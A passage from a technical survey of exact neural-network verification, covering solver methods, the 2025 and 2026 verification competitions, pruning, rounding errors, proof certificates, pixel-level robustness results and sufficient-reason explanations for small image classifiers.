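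This also explains why Fischetti and Jo had trouble with 70 units while Tjeng and colleagues could handle tens of thousands. Fischetti and Jo didn't restrict how far a pixel could change, so the limits on each unit had to cover every image.

For global queries on larger networks, researchers often give up on proof. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, describe the exact models as either too loose or too large. They propose the kind of step-by-step uphill search described in the previous section, restarted from random points near the best input found so far. Any counterexample the search finds is valid, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

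### Adding stronger constraints

Better constraints can reduce the number of splits without changing the network. Anderson and colleagues tested the extra inequalities described in the previous section on a digit classifier with 692 ReLU units. They ran 100 local queries with a limit of 30 minutes each. The standard four constraints averaged 1,233 seconds, and 79 of the queries ran out of time. With the extra inequalities, the average fell to 174 seconds. (These are geometric means, which give less weight to very long runs.)

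Solvers already add some general-purpose inequalities, called cuts. When Anderson and colleagues turned these off and used only the standard constraints, all 100 queries timed out, so the solver's built-in methods account for much of the speed. The choice of solver also matters. On network A, Tjeng and colleagues averaged 3.5 seconds with Gurobi, but 19 and 36 seconds with two open-source alternatives.

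When the stronger formulation used extra copies of each unit's inputs, it averaged 890 seconds on the ordinary network, which was faster than the standard constraints. On a second network, trained with a penalty on large weights, it took 1,120 seconds, while the standard constraints took 435. The version that adds inequalities only when needed took 9 seconds on the second network.

### SMT solvers and fast linear bounds

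An SMT solver, which handles logical formulas that contain arithmetic, keeps each ReLU unit as an explicit choice between on and off. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that this encoding has a solution exactly when the mixed-integer encoding does. The two solvers should therefore agree on every query, but they search differently.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, delays splitting as long as it can. It first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints while ignoring the link between each unit's sum and its output. Then it repairs the units whose output doesn't match their sum. For example, if a unit has a sum of 0.3 and an output of 0.5, Reluplex changes one to match the other and adjusts the remaining values to satisfy the linear constraints again. A repair can break another unit, so the same unit may need repair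 repeatedly. Reluplex splits on a unit only after it has needed repair several times. Its successor, Marabou, follows the same general approach with better bound tightening and can work on several cases in parallel.

SMT solvers can also learn from failed cases. If no input can switch unit 3 on while unit 8 is off, the solver can record that combination and skip it for the rest of the search. A newer program called NeuralSAT combines this technique with bounds on the network's values.

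On digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues' method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the nearest counterexample. They took Reluplex's times from another paper, so the two methods may have run on different machines, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

The program alpha-beta-CROWN still uses branch and bound, but it usually replaces the linear program for each case with a faster calculation. It bounds the output of every unstable unit with two straight lines, one above and one below. It then works back from the network's output to the pixels, replacing each of these units with whichever line gives a safe limit. The result is one linear formula that is never below the real output, or never above it if a lower limit is needed. Its extreme value is easy to calculate because it occurs when each pixel is at one end of its range.

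In the two-pixel network, the two upper lines add up to 1, the same limit the relaxation gave in step 1.

This calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can handle many cases at once. The "alpha" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to the slopes of the lower lines. Any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, and the program adjusts the slopes to get the best limit. The "beta" refers to other adjustable numbers that account for the splits so far, such as "unit 7 is on". The limits can be looser than those from a linear program, but each case takes far less time. For smaller networks, alpha-beta-CROWN also uses a mixed-integer solver.

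### The 2026 competition

Developers of these programs compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2026 contest, which had 13 ranked programs and 3,618 problems. A program earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, zero for no answer, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The 2025 rankings below come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

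| Program | 2025 | 2026 | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1st | 1st | Branch and bound with fast linear bounds |
| Vibecheck | Did not compete | 2nd | Several bounding methods, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound on a graphics processor |
| PyRAT | 3rd | 3rd | Layer-by-layer calculation of possible outputs, with splitting |
| NeuralSAT | 2nd | 4th | SMT-style search that learns from failed cases |

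Vibecheck's developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. Marabou was not ranked in either year. The final score adds up results from every group of problems, so a program can lose places because it doesn't support some types of network.

The networks vary enormously in size. (The figures below count parameters, meaning weights and biases, rather than ReLU units.)

| Problem group | Parameters | Varying inputs | Average time limit per problem |
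|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Small images | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 seconds |
| Colour photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Two-input test networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16, a large photograph classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 20 minutes |

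These are the sizes of the problems set, and a program may fail to solve them in time. The sizes can also make the field look more advanced than it is. According to Kaulen and colleagues, some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, and the designers of the transformer problems used few layers because transformers are so hard to verify.

The networks with two or five inputs are also easier because a solver can split the input ranges instead of the units. Halving each of five ranges gives 32 smaller boxes, and each box is more like a local query. Rules that cover a large part of the input space are therefore realistic for such networks. For a digit image, halving every pixel's range would give 2^784 boxes.

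### Making the network easier to solve

Another option is to change the network, for example by pruning it, which means removing weights or whole units that seem to matter little. Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues tested this on more than 1,000 networks in *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (2026). Pruning made solving between 10 and 10,000 times faster, with the largest gains on the most complex networks.

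Part of the gain from pruning comes from having fewer units and variables. Pruning also tightens the bounds, because removing a weight removes its contribution to the possible range of a unit's sum. The narrower range carries over to later layers, so deep, narrow networks benefit most. However, the networks in this study approximated a mathematical test function and a chemical process, and image classifiers might respond differently.

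Networks can also be trained to make solving easier. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) adds penalties for wide bounds, unstable units and loose relaxations to the usual training objective. The penalties cut solution times by a factor of up to 10,000 with similar accuracy, again on networks that approximate numerical functions. In Anderson and colleagues' digit experiments, 73% of units were stable in a network trained with a simple penalty on large weights, compared with 28% in one trained without it, and the average time with the extra inequalities fell from 174 to 9 seconds. The penalized network also trained for longer, which may account for some of the improvement.

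These methods analyse a different network from the original, and it can make different mistakes even if its error rate is the same. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the output-layer weights to zero in their 500-unit classifier. The average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, while the error rate on test images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. With 90% of the first-layer weights removed, the time fell to 22 seconds, but the error rate rose to 4.93%, and they think the network also became less robust.

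Someone who is still choosing a network can deploy the pruned one, so that the proof applies to the network in use. If the goal is to understand an existing network, a proof about the pruned version does not transfer, but counterexamples are more useful because one can run them through the original network to see whether they still break the rule. Lastruccio and colleagues cite work that uses a pruned network as a stand-in for the original in this way, with good results on verification tasks.

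If pruning removes all of a unit's incoming weights, the unit's output is constant. Deleting the unit and adding its effect on the next layer to that layer's biases simplifies the pruned network without changing any of its outputs.

### Rounding errors and checkable proofs

Even with the right network, an "exact" answer can be wrong because computers round numbers. Suppose a unit adds 100,000,000 to an input x between 0 and 1, then subtracts 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic the result is x. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart, so adding x has no effect and the result is always 0. A solver using exact arithmetic could correctly prove that the unit outputs at least 0.5 whenever x is at least 0.5, but the deployed network would break that rule every time. Software that cancelled the two large numbers before adding x would return x, so the same weights can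 behave differently in different software.

Researchers have exploited this deliberately. In 2020, Jia and Rinard found images that a complete verifier had certified as robust, and nearby images that the real network misclassified. Zombori and colleagues then combined very large and very small numbers to build a network with a hidden behaviour that the verifier missed. Ordinary networks rarely contain such extreme values, so the second attack matters most when the network comes from an untrustworthy source. The first attack is a concern for any proof with a very small margin.

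The 2026 competition changed its rules partly for this reason. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated conditions, so one program could prove a rule while another received credit for refuting it. Ladner and colleagues now run each proposed counterexample through a fixed version of standard software. The input must meet its conditions exactly. If the output misses its conditions by no more than 0.0001, the program still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against a rival's proof. They acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so the result in borderline cases still depends on the software.

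For errors in the solver's own arithmetic, there is a better remedy: the solver can produce a certificate that a simple program checks with exact fractions. The two-pixel rule shows how this works. In the case where the first unit is on and the second is off, a counterexample would have to satisfy three conditions:

- x1 ≤ 1
- x1 + x2 ≥ 1.6
- x1 − x2 ≥ 0.6

Adding the last two constraints gives 2·x1 ≥ 2.2, but doubling the first gives 2·x1 ≤ 2, so no image can satisfy all three. The multipliers 2, 1 and 1 form a Farkas certificate, which anyone can check without trusting the solver that found it. Such a certificate exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

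Gokavarapu shows how to combine certificates for individual steps, such as tightening a bound or dropping a case, into a proof of the whole rule. Each certificate for an impossible case can be short, because it needs at most one more nonzero multiplier than there are variables. But every case the search drops needs its own certificate, so a query with millions of cases gives a very long proof.

A certificate of this kind proves the rule for the network in exact arithmetic, but it does not cover rounding when the deployed network runs. One way to account for rounding is to calculate how much it could change the scores and prove the rule with a larger margin than that. Some verifiers build rounding into their bounds instead, and PyRAT's developers say theirs does so on ordinary processors.

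## What have exact queries shown about small image classifiers?

Exact queries have mostly exposed weaknesses in small image classifiers. Researchers have used them to find digit images that get a different label when two or three pixels change, and failures that ordinary attack tests miss. The queries have shown less about how these networks recognise a digit, although researchers can use work from 2026 to prove which hidden units are enough to reproduce a network's scores on a group of images.

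### What hidden units respond to most

Fischetti and Jo trained a network with three hidden layers of eight ReLU units that classified 93.04% of the MNIST test images correctly. They searched all possible 28 × 28 greyscale images for the one that gives each unit its highest output. Researchers often make such images to try to see which feature a unit detects, such as a loop or a vertical stroke. Fischetti and Jo's images showed no recognisable pattern.

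The usual way to find the image that most activates a unit is gradient ascent. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that this method looks only for a local maximum, and that someone has to choose the step size and when to stop. If the resulting picture looks like noise, the unit may respond most to noise, or the search may have stopped short of the best image. If the picture is proven optimal, no other image gives the unit a higher output, so the noise comes from the network rather than the search.

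The best image is still weak evidence about what the unit does with real digits, because almost none of the images in the search look like digits. For a first-layer unit, the best image has a 1 at every pixel with a positive weight and a 0 at every pixel with a negative weight. It therefore shows only the sign of each weight, and a weight of 0.001 looks the same as a weight of 2. Some pixels near the border are blank in every MNIST training image. Their weights don't affect the training error, so they typically keep their random initial signs, which show up as random specks in the best image.

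Deeper units have a similar problem. With the activation pattern fixed, a third-layer unit's output is a linear function of the pixels, and the 16 units in the first two layers add 16 constraints on those pixels. Such a linear program always has a best solution in which at most 16 of the 784 pixels are grey and the rest are black or white. Real digits usually have many grey pixels along the edges of their strokes, so the best image could look unnatural even if the unit had learned a sensible feature.

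Gradient ascent also tends to produce unnatural images. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) notes that an unrestricted search often gives fine, rapidly varying patterns that are hard to interpret, so researchers typically restrict how the image can vary. A mixed-integer program could similarly limit the difference between neighbouring pixels, using only linear constraints. The solver would then find the smooth image that activates the unit most, but the image would be smooth because of the constraints, not because of the unit.

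### The smallest edits that change a label

Fischetti and Jo searched for the smallest total pixel change that would make the network misread a digit as the one five places further on (0 as 5, or 6 as 1). Changing two or three well-chosen pixels was often enough, even though the wrong digit's score had to be at least 20% higher than every other score. When each pixel could change by at most 0.2, the solver had to change more pixels. In both cases, the changes looked very different from the random noise common in such experiments.

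A person would still read the original digit after an edit of two or three pixels, so the network does not rely on overall shape as a person does. However, the network was tiny and had a fairly high error rate. It is also possible that a smaller edit would have made the network choose a different wrong digit.

Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, study larger networks and ask whether changing at most k pixels, each to any value, can alter the label. For k = 5, a 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of pixels to consider.

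Their program avoids checking each set by calculating a linear lower limit on the gap between the right digit's score and another digit's score. Because the formula is linear, the program can easily calculate the most that each pixel can reduce the gap, and the k largest reductions together give the worst case. If the gap is still positive in that case, one calculation has ruled out all the sets. Otherwise, the program divides the sets into groups, which have tighter limits, and tries again. It gives a single set to a mixed-integer solver only as a last resort, which happened in 7.4% of the successful proofs.

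One of their digit classifiers has 1,000 units and correctly classifies 99 of the 100 test digits they tried. The results for those 99 digits were:

| Pixels that may change | Label change known | No label change possible | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 91 | 0 |
| 4 | 17 | 81 | 1 |
| 5 | 31 | 47 | 21 |
| 6 | 40 | 13 | 46 |

Changing three pixels can fool the network on exactly 8 of the 99 digits. This network seems much more robust than Fischetti and Jo's, but it is hard to say why, because the two differ in size, accuracy and probably training. For some digits, Deng and colleagues prove that changing k pixels cannot fool the network and also find a change of k + 1 pixels that does, so the minimum is exactly k + 1.

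They also retrained this network to resist few-pixel changes. The number of digits known to be misclassified after some five-pixel change stayed about the same (31 of 99 before, 30 of 100 after), but the number proven to keep their label under every five-pixel change rose from 47 to 61. The retraining seems to have made the network easier to analyse without making it much harder to fool.

### How many failures do searches miss?

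An exact query can show how many images a network fails on in total, while a test that only searches for failures gives a minimum. Tjeng and colleagues compared the two on all 10,000 MNIST test images. For the search, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong attack that starts from a random allowed change and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the network's error, while keeping every pixel within the limit.

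The table covers four networks with the same architecture, each trained to resist changes of the size shown. An image counts as an error if the network misclassifies it unchanged or after some allowed change. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out images the network misclassifies unchanged.

| Largest change per pixel | Error on unchanged images | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
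|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At 0.1, PGD missed 27 images, which may not matter much in practice. At 0.4, it missed 976, and the network's true error rate was almost 10 percentage points higher than the rate measured with PGD.

PGD finds a counterexample only if its starting point leads to one. Fewer starting points do so when the nearest counterexample is almost as far away as the limit allows, and Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss on such images. In this analysis they used one random start per image, so more starts would probably have found some of the missed counterexamples.

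More searching does not always find a counterexample, though. Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that someone could make a network look robust by training it to have its counterexamples near the edge of the allowed range. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) similarly trained small networks to fail at chosen points near that edge and to resist PGD everywhere else. They then attacked each network with PGD, using 1,000 starts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a combination of other attacks. They kept only the counterexamples that these attacks missed, which left 206 across 26 networks.

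These counterexamples occupy tiny regions of the input space. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the average distance from a planted counterexample to an input with the right label was less than 0.001. The inputs were random lists of at most 75 numbers with random labels, so the result shows that such regions can exist, but not that they are common in ordinary classifiers.

Attack results can also mislead when comparing networks. PGD found error rates of 4.11% for network A and 4.10% for network B from the previous section. The exact rate for A is 4.38%, but the rate for B could be from 4.21% to 7.21% because the solver ran out of time on some images. B could therefore be slightly better than A or much worse.

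**False proofs.** Zhou and colleagues built their networks mainly to test verifiers, since any "proof" that a planted counterexample does not exist must be wrong. Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs on two networks with average pooling. Both used a software library that wrongly treated all pooling windows as adjacent and non-overlapping, an error its developers have since fixed. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs on three networks, two of them small vision transformers. No verifier gave a false proof on the ordinary fully connected ReLU networks. Kaulen and colleagues included a problem set of this kind in the 2025 verification competition.

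Deng and colleagues later found that the same library gave false proofs about few-pixel changes. Its code treated every input as between 0 and 1, even for networks that use rescaled pixel values. Even a well-established verifier's results are therefore worth checking against known counterexamples.

**Comparing types of network.** Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2021), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, used proofs to compare an ordinary digit classifier with a binarised one. They reduced the images to black and white, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Tjeng and colleagues. The figures below are shares of images:

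| Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved safe at 0.1 | Proved safe at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.22% | 94.33% | 80.68% |
| Binarised | 95.6% | 88.24% | 61.78% |

The binarised network was much faster to check but less robust. Its share of safe images fell by almost 34 percentage points at 0.3, compared with under 18 for the ordinary network. Time limits cannot explain the difference, because they affected only about 1% of the ordinary network's queries and none of the binarised network's.

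### Which changes and hidden units matter?

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* uses the confidence thresholds described earlier to examine what one digit classifier is sensitive to. It compares the classifier's thresholds for four types of change, including brightness changes and occlusion (covering part of the image). A higher threshold means that the change can overturn predictions made with higher confidence, so the comparison shows how vulnerable the classifier is to each type of change over all inputs, which error rates do not show.

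In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) remove hidden units one at a time to find which ones matter, fixing each removed unit's output at zero. After each removal, they check whether the reduced network's scores stay within a set tolerance of the original scores for every input close to the chosen images. To do this, they join the original and reduced networks into one with a shared input, then use a verifier to search for a nearby input on which the scores differ by more than the tolerance. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, they leave the unit out; otherwise, they put it back. They call the reduced network a "circuit", the usual term in interpretability research, but it is not a logical circuit.

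Most earlier methods check the match only on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues ran both versions on MNIST:

| Method | Average units kept | Match holds for all nearby inputs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 12.6 | 19.2% of reduced networks | 0.3 seconds |
| Proof | 15.8 | 100% of reduced networks | 612 seconds |

The proved networks needed only about three more units on average, so the sampling method had usually left out units that mattered. On three other image datasets, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the sample-based networks passed the exact check.

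Fixing units at zero is somewhat arbitrary, because a unit may never output zero on the images in question. In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues therefore let the removed units take any values they could produce on nearby inputs. Of the MNIST networks found by fixing units at zero, 58% passed this test, as did 56% of those found by fixing units at their average values. The networks found by proof all passed and were slightly smaller, with an average of 17 units, compared with 20 for fixing at zero and 19 for fixing at the average.

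Removing units one at a time can leave more units than necessary, since the result may depend on the order of removal. Hadad and colleagues check for this by finding groups of units from which any valid reduced network must keep at least one. These groups give a lower limit on the network's size. In some runs, the network they had found matched this limit, so no smaller valid network could exist.

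These results are among the clearest examples of exact queries revealing how an image classifier works. But they apply only near the chosen images, and they can show that a unit is needed without showing what it detects.

### From a label to a proved statement

*Demo 2*, an interactive web page by Michael Khalfin, presents a network that reads digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, followed by ten outputs. Khalfin describes the first-layer units as detectors of a "frame", a "spine" and a "belt". The second layer combines them, so that the score for 0 rises with the frame and falls with the spine and the belt. This is plausible, since a 0 is a ring with an empty middle.

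The model behind the demonstration is approximate, although the page calls it exact at one point. The hidden units use GELU, a smooth curve similar to ReLU. Finitely many linear constraints cannot reproduce GELU exactly, so Khalfin encloses each unit's curve between two straight lines. Like a relaxation, the resulting model allows everything the network can do and more. A rule proved with it is therefore true of the network, but an apparent counterexample may not be real.

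Even with an exact model, proving that a unit "detects a frame" requires defining what counts as a frame and how high an output counts as detection. One can then test separately whether every image with a frame gives a high output and whether every image with a high output has a frame.

Suppose a unit gives each of the 24 border pixels a weight of 1, ignores the 25 inner pixels and has a bias of −10. If every border pixel is at least 0.9, the weighted sum is at least 11.6, so a frame always produces a high output. But a 7 drawn along the top and right edges fills 13 border pixels and also gives a positive sum, 3, while a completely filled square gives 14. Calling this unit a frame detector would leave out the other images that activate it. Raising the threshold from 0 to 11 would exclude the 7 but not the filled square.

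According to the page, the work formally verifies the units' properties, but its results are about robustness. In a test on 600 digits, predictions for the digit 1 remained reliable when each pixel could change by up to 0.02, while those for 4 deteriorated at smaller changes. These results don't show whether the frame, spine and belt labels are right.

One could test the first-layer labels exactly, even though the units use GELU. Each unit receives a weighted sum of the pixels, and GELU increases with that sum wherever its output is positive. The lowest sum that any image with a frame can produce therefore shows whether the unit always responds to frames. For the second layer and the digit scores, one could train a similar network with ReLU units. Six ReLU units have at most 64 activation patterns, so the network would reduce to at most 64 sets of linear formulas, few enough to check each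 one.

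## Which pixels are enough to force a decision?

An exact query can also explain a single prediction. If the values of some pixels in an image force the network's answer, whatever values the other pixels take, those pixels form a sufficient reason for that answer. The rule is "if these pixels have these values, the class is 3". In *Logic for Explainable AI*, Darwiche (2023) gives two other names for a sufficient reason, "PI-explanation" (for prime implicant, a term from logic) and "abductive explanation".

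The whole image is always a sufficient reason, so the aim is to find a short one. A reason is minimal if dropping any pixel from it would break the guarantee, and it is a smallest reason if no other reason has fewer pixels. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, give an example with three features. The second and third features together force the class, but neither does alone, so the pair is minimal. It is not a smallest reason, because the first feature forces the class by itself. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that one input can have several minimal reasons.

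### Finding a minimal reason

The deletion algorithm starts from the whole image and tries to free one pixel at a time:

1. Fix every pixel at its value in the image.
2. Free one pixel, so that it can take any value in its range, and ask the solver whether the label can now change.
3. If the label cannot change, leave the pixel free. If it can, fix the pixel again and keep it in the reason.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other pixels.

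This takes one solver call per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST image. One pass is enough because freeing more pixels later only adds ways to change the label, so a pixel that had to stay fixed early on must still be fixed at the end.

The two-pixel network answers "same" when the pixels differ by less than 0.6. For the image (0.5, 0.5), freeing x1 allows a difference of at most 0.5, so x1 stays free. Freeing x2 as well would allow (1, 0), which is "different", so x2 stays fixed and the reason is x2 = 0.5. Fixing either pixel at 0.5 forces the answer, so the order determines which one the algorithm returns. Starting with x2 would have given x1 = 0.5.

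The image (0.9, 0.8) is also classified as "same", but both pixels are needed to force that decision. Freeing x1 allows (0, 0.8), and freeing x2 allows (0.9, 0), both of which are "different".

### Finding the smallest reason

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applies the deletion algorithm to neural networks, using Fischetti and Jo's translation. It also describes a second algorithm that finds a smallest reason.

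The second algorithm uses counterexamples to choose which pixels to fix. Suppose we fix a few pixels and the solver finds an image with a different label. Every sufficient reason must include at least one of the pixels that changed, because otherwise it would allow the same counterexample. The algorithm keeps a list of these sets of changed pixels. In each round, it finds a minimum hitting set, which is the smallest group of pixels that includes at least one from every set on the list. It then fixes only those pixels and calls the solver again.

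If the label can no longer change, the group is a sufficient reason. No reason can be smaller, because every reason has to include a pixel from each set on the list. If the label can still change, the new counterexample adds another set. For the image (0.9, 0.8), the rounds could go like this:

| Fixed pixels | Counterexample | Changed pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | x1 and x2 |
| x1 | (0.9, 0) | x2 |
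| x2 | (0, 0.8) | x1 |
| x1 and x2 | None exists | |

This took four solver calls, while the deletion algorithm needed two. In the worst case, the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

### The 2018 results

Ignatiev and colleagues first tried both algorithms on 12 small datasets with 9 to 32 features each, including medical records and congressional votes. Each network had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 ReLU units. They allowed a total of 30 minutes to explain all the examples in a dataset.

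A mixed-integer solver found a minimal reason in less than a second on average in every dataset. These reasons contained an average of 60.5% of the features. The best SMT solver averaged up to five seconds per reason and failed to finish one dataset. Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that the mixed-integer solver was consistently faster, although their table shows the SMT solver was slightly faster on two datasets.

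The smallest reasons took much longer to find and were usually only a little shorter. The mixed-integer solver finished nine of the 12 datasets, and the SMT solver finished seven. On one heart disease dataset with 13 features, the average length fell from 8.6 to 7.9 features, but the average time rose from 0.3 to 5.1 seconds.

Some of the reasons were short enough to read. For one member of the U.S. House of Representatives whom the networks classified as a Republican, three to five of 16 votes were enough to force the answer. However, the reason was different for each of four networks trained separately on the same data. A sufficient reason explains what one network does, and another network may reach the same answer for a different reason.

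On MNIST, the reasons were far longer, even though each network had only 15 or 20 hidden units and had to tell just two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. The average reason covered between 46.4% and 80.3% of the 784 pixels, with an overall mean of 63.9%, or about 501 pixels. The mixed-integer solver took about 53 seconds per reason. The SMT solvers found none within an hour, and neither kind of solver found a smallest reason in that time.

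### Does a rule about 500 pixels explain anything?

We learn almost nothing about digits in general from such a rule, because it requires about 500 pixels to have exact grey values, and another handwritten digit is very unlikely to match them all.

The choice of pixels is also partly arbitrary. Ignatiev and colleagues freed pixels from the top left to the bottom right, which left reasons concentrated in the bottom part of the image. They acknowledge that such reasons give a user no reasonable hint about why the network chose that digit. Freeing the pixels far from the centre first, or the dark ones first, produced reasons that looked more sensible. But all of these reasons are equally valid, so one may look sensible because of the chosen order rather than because of how the network works.

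The length of a reason can still be informative about the network. For example, if changing any one of 200 non-overlapping pairs of pixels could change the label, every reason would need at least 200 pixels, one from each pair. Fischetti and Jo often needed to change only two or three pixels to fool their network, so we should expect long reasons from networks like theirs. But reasons can also be short, as in Darwiche's example of a network and an image for which three white pixels force the answer 0.

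The reasons also show that blank pixels matter. None of the reasons that Ignatiev and colleagues display for a 1 follows the digit's shape exactly. The researchers explain that a 1 often fits inside the shape of a 3, so some of the blank pixels around the 1 have to stay fixed to rule out a 3.

### Reasons that hold only near the example

Reasons become shorter if the free pixels can change only by a limited amount. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) computes such reasons with the deletion algorithm and the verifier Marabou.

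The answer depends strongly on the limit on how much each pixel can change. For the two-pixel image (0.9, 0.8), the label cannot change with a limit of 0.3, so neither pixel has to be fixed. With a limit of 0.45, fixing either pixel is enough. With no limit, both must be fixed. Wu and colleagues show an MNIST image of a 0 for which no pixels need fixing if each can change by at most 0.01. Someone has to choose the limit, and no value is obviously right.

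VeriX chooses the order by inverting each pixel in turn and measuring how much the network's confidence changes. It frees the least influential pixels first. With a limit of 0.05, the reasons for MNIST images averaged 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order.

Each pixel in the reason also has a counterexample, which shows how the network's answer could change if that pixel were free. Wu and colleagues use the counterexamples to group the pixels in one reason for classifying an image as a 1, according to whether they rule out an 8, a 5 or a 2. This grouping makes a long reason easier to interpret than a single block of highlighted pixels.

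*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a faster successor called VeriX+. It tries to free half of the remaining pixels in a single call. If the label cannot change, all of them stay free. If it can, VeriX+ splits the group and tries again. This gives the same reason as checking the pixels one at a time. VeriX+ also orders the pixels better, based on how far the predicted class's score could fall when each pixel varies within the limit.

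| Network | VeriX: pixels in reason | VeriX: time (s) | VeriX+: pixels in reason | VeriX+: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 186.7 | 92.3 | 179.5 | 28.4 |
| Digits, convolutional | 105.7 | 439.2 | 100.8 | 42.0 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569.0 | 1,897.6 | 355.8 | 251.0 |

The limit was 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. The averages leave out images whose label cannot change within the limit, since their reasons would contain no pixels. These networks are still small. The fully connected digit classifier, for example, has two hidden layers of 10 units.

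The length of a reason can help flag wrong predictions and inputs that aren't digits. On the fully connected digit network, reasons averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues also tested the convolutional digit network on greyscale versions of traffic signs and everyday photographs. Reason length separated these from real digits better than the network's confidence did, scoring 98% for traffic signs and 93% for photographs, where guessing scores 50%. But computing a reason takes much longer than reading off the network's confidence.

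### Fewer and cheaper solver calls

Testing every pixel separately, in parallel, and freeing all those that pass would be much faster but can give a false reason. For the image (0.5, 0.5), each pixel passes while the other is fixed, but freeing both allows (1, 0).

If freeing one pixel can change the label while all the others are fixed, that pixel belongs to every sufficient reason. Such pixels are therefore safe to add in parallel, and their number is a lower limit on the length of any reason. According to Boumazouza and colleagues, Bassan and Katz's *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) reuses the results of single-pixel tests and proves limits on the size of a reason, but it is much slower than VeriX+.

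FAME frees many pixels at once by using linear bounds like those in alpha-beta-CROWN. Like Deng and colleagues' program for few-pixel changes, it adds up the most that each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead. If the total for a group of pixels is less than the guaranteed lead over every wrong class, the whole group can stay free. FAME then recalculates the bounds and looks for more pixels to free. To keep the bounds tight, it limits how many additional pixels can vary in each round.

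Some of the pixels that remain fixed may still be unnecessary because the bounds are not exact. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore finish with VeriX+ when they want a minimal reason. Compared with VeriX+ alone, this combination reduced the average length of the reasons from 160 to 114 pixels and the time from 57 to 34 seconds on the convolutional digit network. On one of the two traffic-sign networks, it was six times faster, but the reasons were slightly longer (333 pixels instead of 313).

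These comparisons call for some caution because VeriX+ averaged 280 pixels on the fully connected digit network in Boumazouza and colleagues' tests, while Wu and colleagues had reported 179.5 for a network with the same accuracy and the same limit. The two tests may have used different settings.

On a larger network that classifies colour photographs, the exact method consistently ran out of time or memory. FAME without the exact step finished, but it freed an average of only 241 of the 1,024 pixels, even though each colour value could change by no more than 2/255. The resulting reasons contained more than three quarters of the image on average, and some of those pixels may have been unnecessary.

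Another way to reduce the computation is to work on a smaller network first. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), Bassan, Elboher and colleagues simplify the network so that any sufficient reason for the simplified version is also sufficient for the original. If the simplified network is too crude to show that a pixel is unnecessary, they restore some of the detail and try again. Running the process to the end gives a minimal reason. Stopping early still gives a valid one, though it may include more pixels than necessary.

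### Reasons that hold with high probability

Another way to deal with long reasons is to accept a weaker guarantee, that the prediction will stay the same with, say, 95% probability when the free pixels take random values. Wu and colleagues mention this approach in *VeriX* but consider the guarantee compromised.

Another difficulty is that fixing a pixel can lower the probability of the decision, although it can never invalidate an exact reason. In the two-pixel network, suppose every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the image (0.9, 0.8), fixing x1 gives "same" 70% of the time and fixing x2 gives it 80% of the time, but fixing neither pixel gives it 84% of the time.

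The deletion algorithm may therefore miss a shorter reason. If we require a probability of 82%, it cannot free either pixel on its own, so it returns both, although fixing no pixels would have been enough. The probabilities also depend on how we choose the random values. Pixels in real images are not independent and random, so a probability calculated as if they were may be a poor guide to the network's behavior on the images it will actually receive.

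### From fixed values to ranges

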